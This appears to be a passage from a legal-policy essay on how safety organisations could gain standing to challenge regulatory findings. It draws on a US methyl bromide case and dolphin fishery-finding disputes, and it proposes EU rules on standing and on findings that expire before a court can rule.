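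American courts sometimes accept a small risk as an injury. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington did so when the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer. Even if the exemptions gave each person only a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, the court could expect two to four of the group's nearly half a million members to fall ill.

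That reasoning works because the members' risks are largely separate. If each of 500,000 people independently faces a 1 in 200,000 chance of harm, the chance that at least one is harmed is about 92 per cent. But if the danger is a single catastrophe that would kill all of them or none, the chance that at least one member is harmed is still 1 in 200,000. Recruiting more members would not raise that chance, so it would not be enough to give a safety organisation standing.

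The EU legislature can avoid this obstacle by letting organisations bring a case without showing injury, as it has done for environmental groups in the Aarhus Regulation. Challengers in the EU would also find it easier to explain what a victory would achieve. The dolphin group had to argue that an American ban would influence New Zealand, which sends only about 8 per cent of its wild-caught finfish exports to the United States. Annulling the sample finding would bring X's developers back under the EU's own duties, whether or not X changed its rules.

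The fishery cases also show a drawback of findings that expire quickly. The 2024 finding on New Zealand expired at the end of 2025, and the judge dismissed the case against it because there was no longer anything to annul. The claimants had to start again with the 2026 finding. They complained that New Zealand could delay protecting the dolphins because each new finding ended the case against the last one. If the sample finding lapsed every two years and the General Court took two years to decide a case, the Commission might never have to defend a finding through to judgment. The recognition clause could prevent this by letting a challenger continue the same case against the replacement finding.
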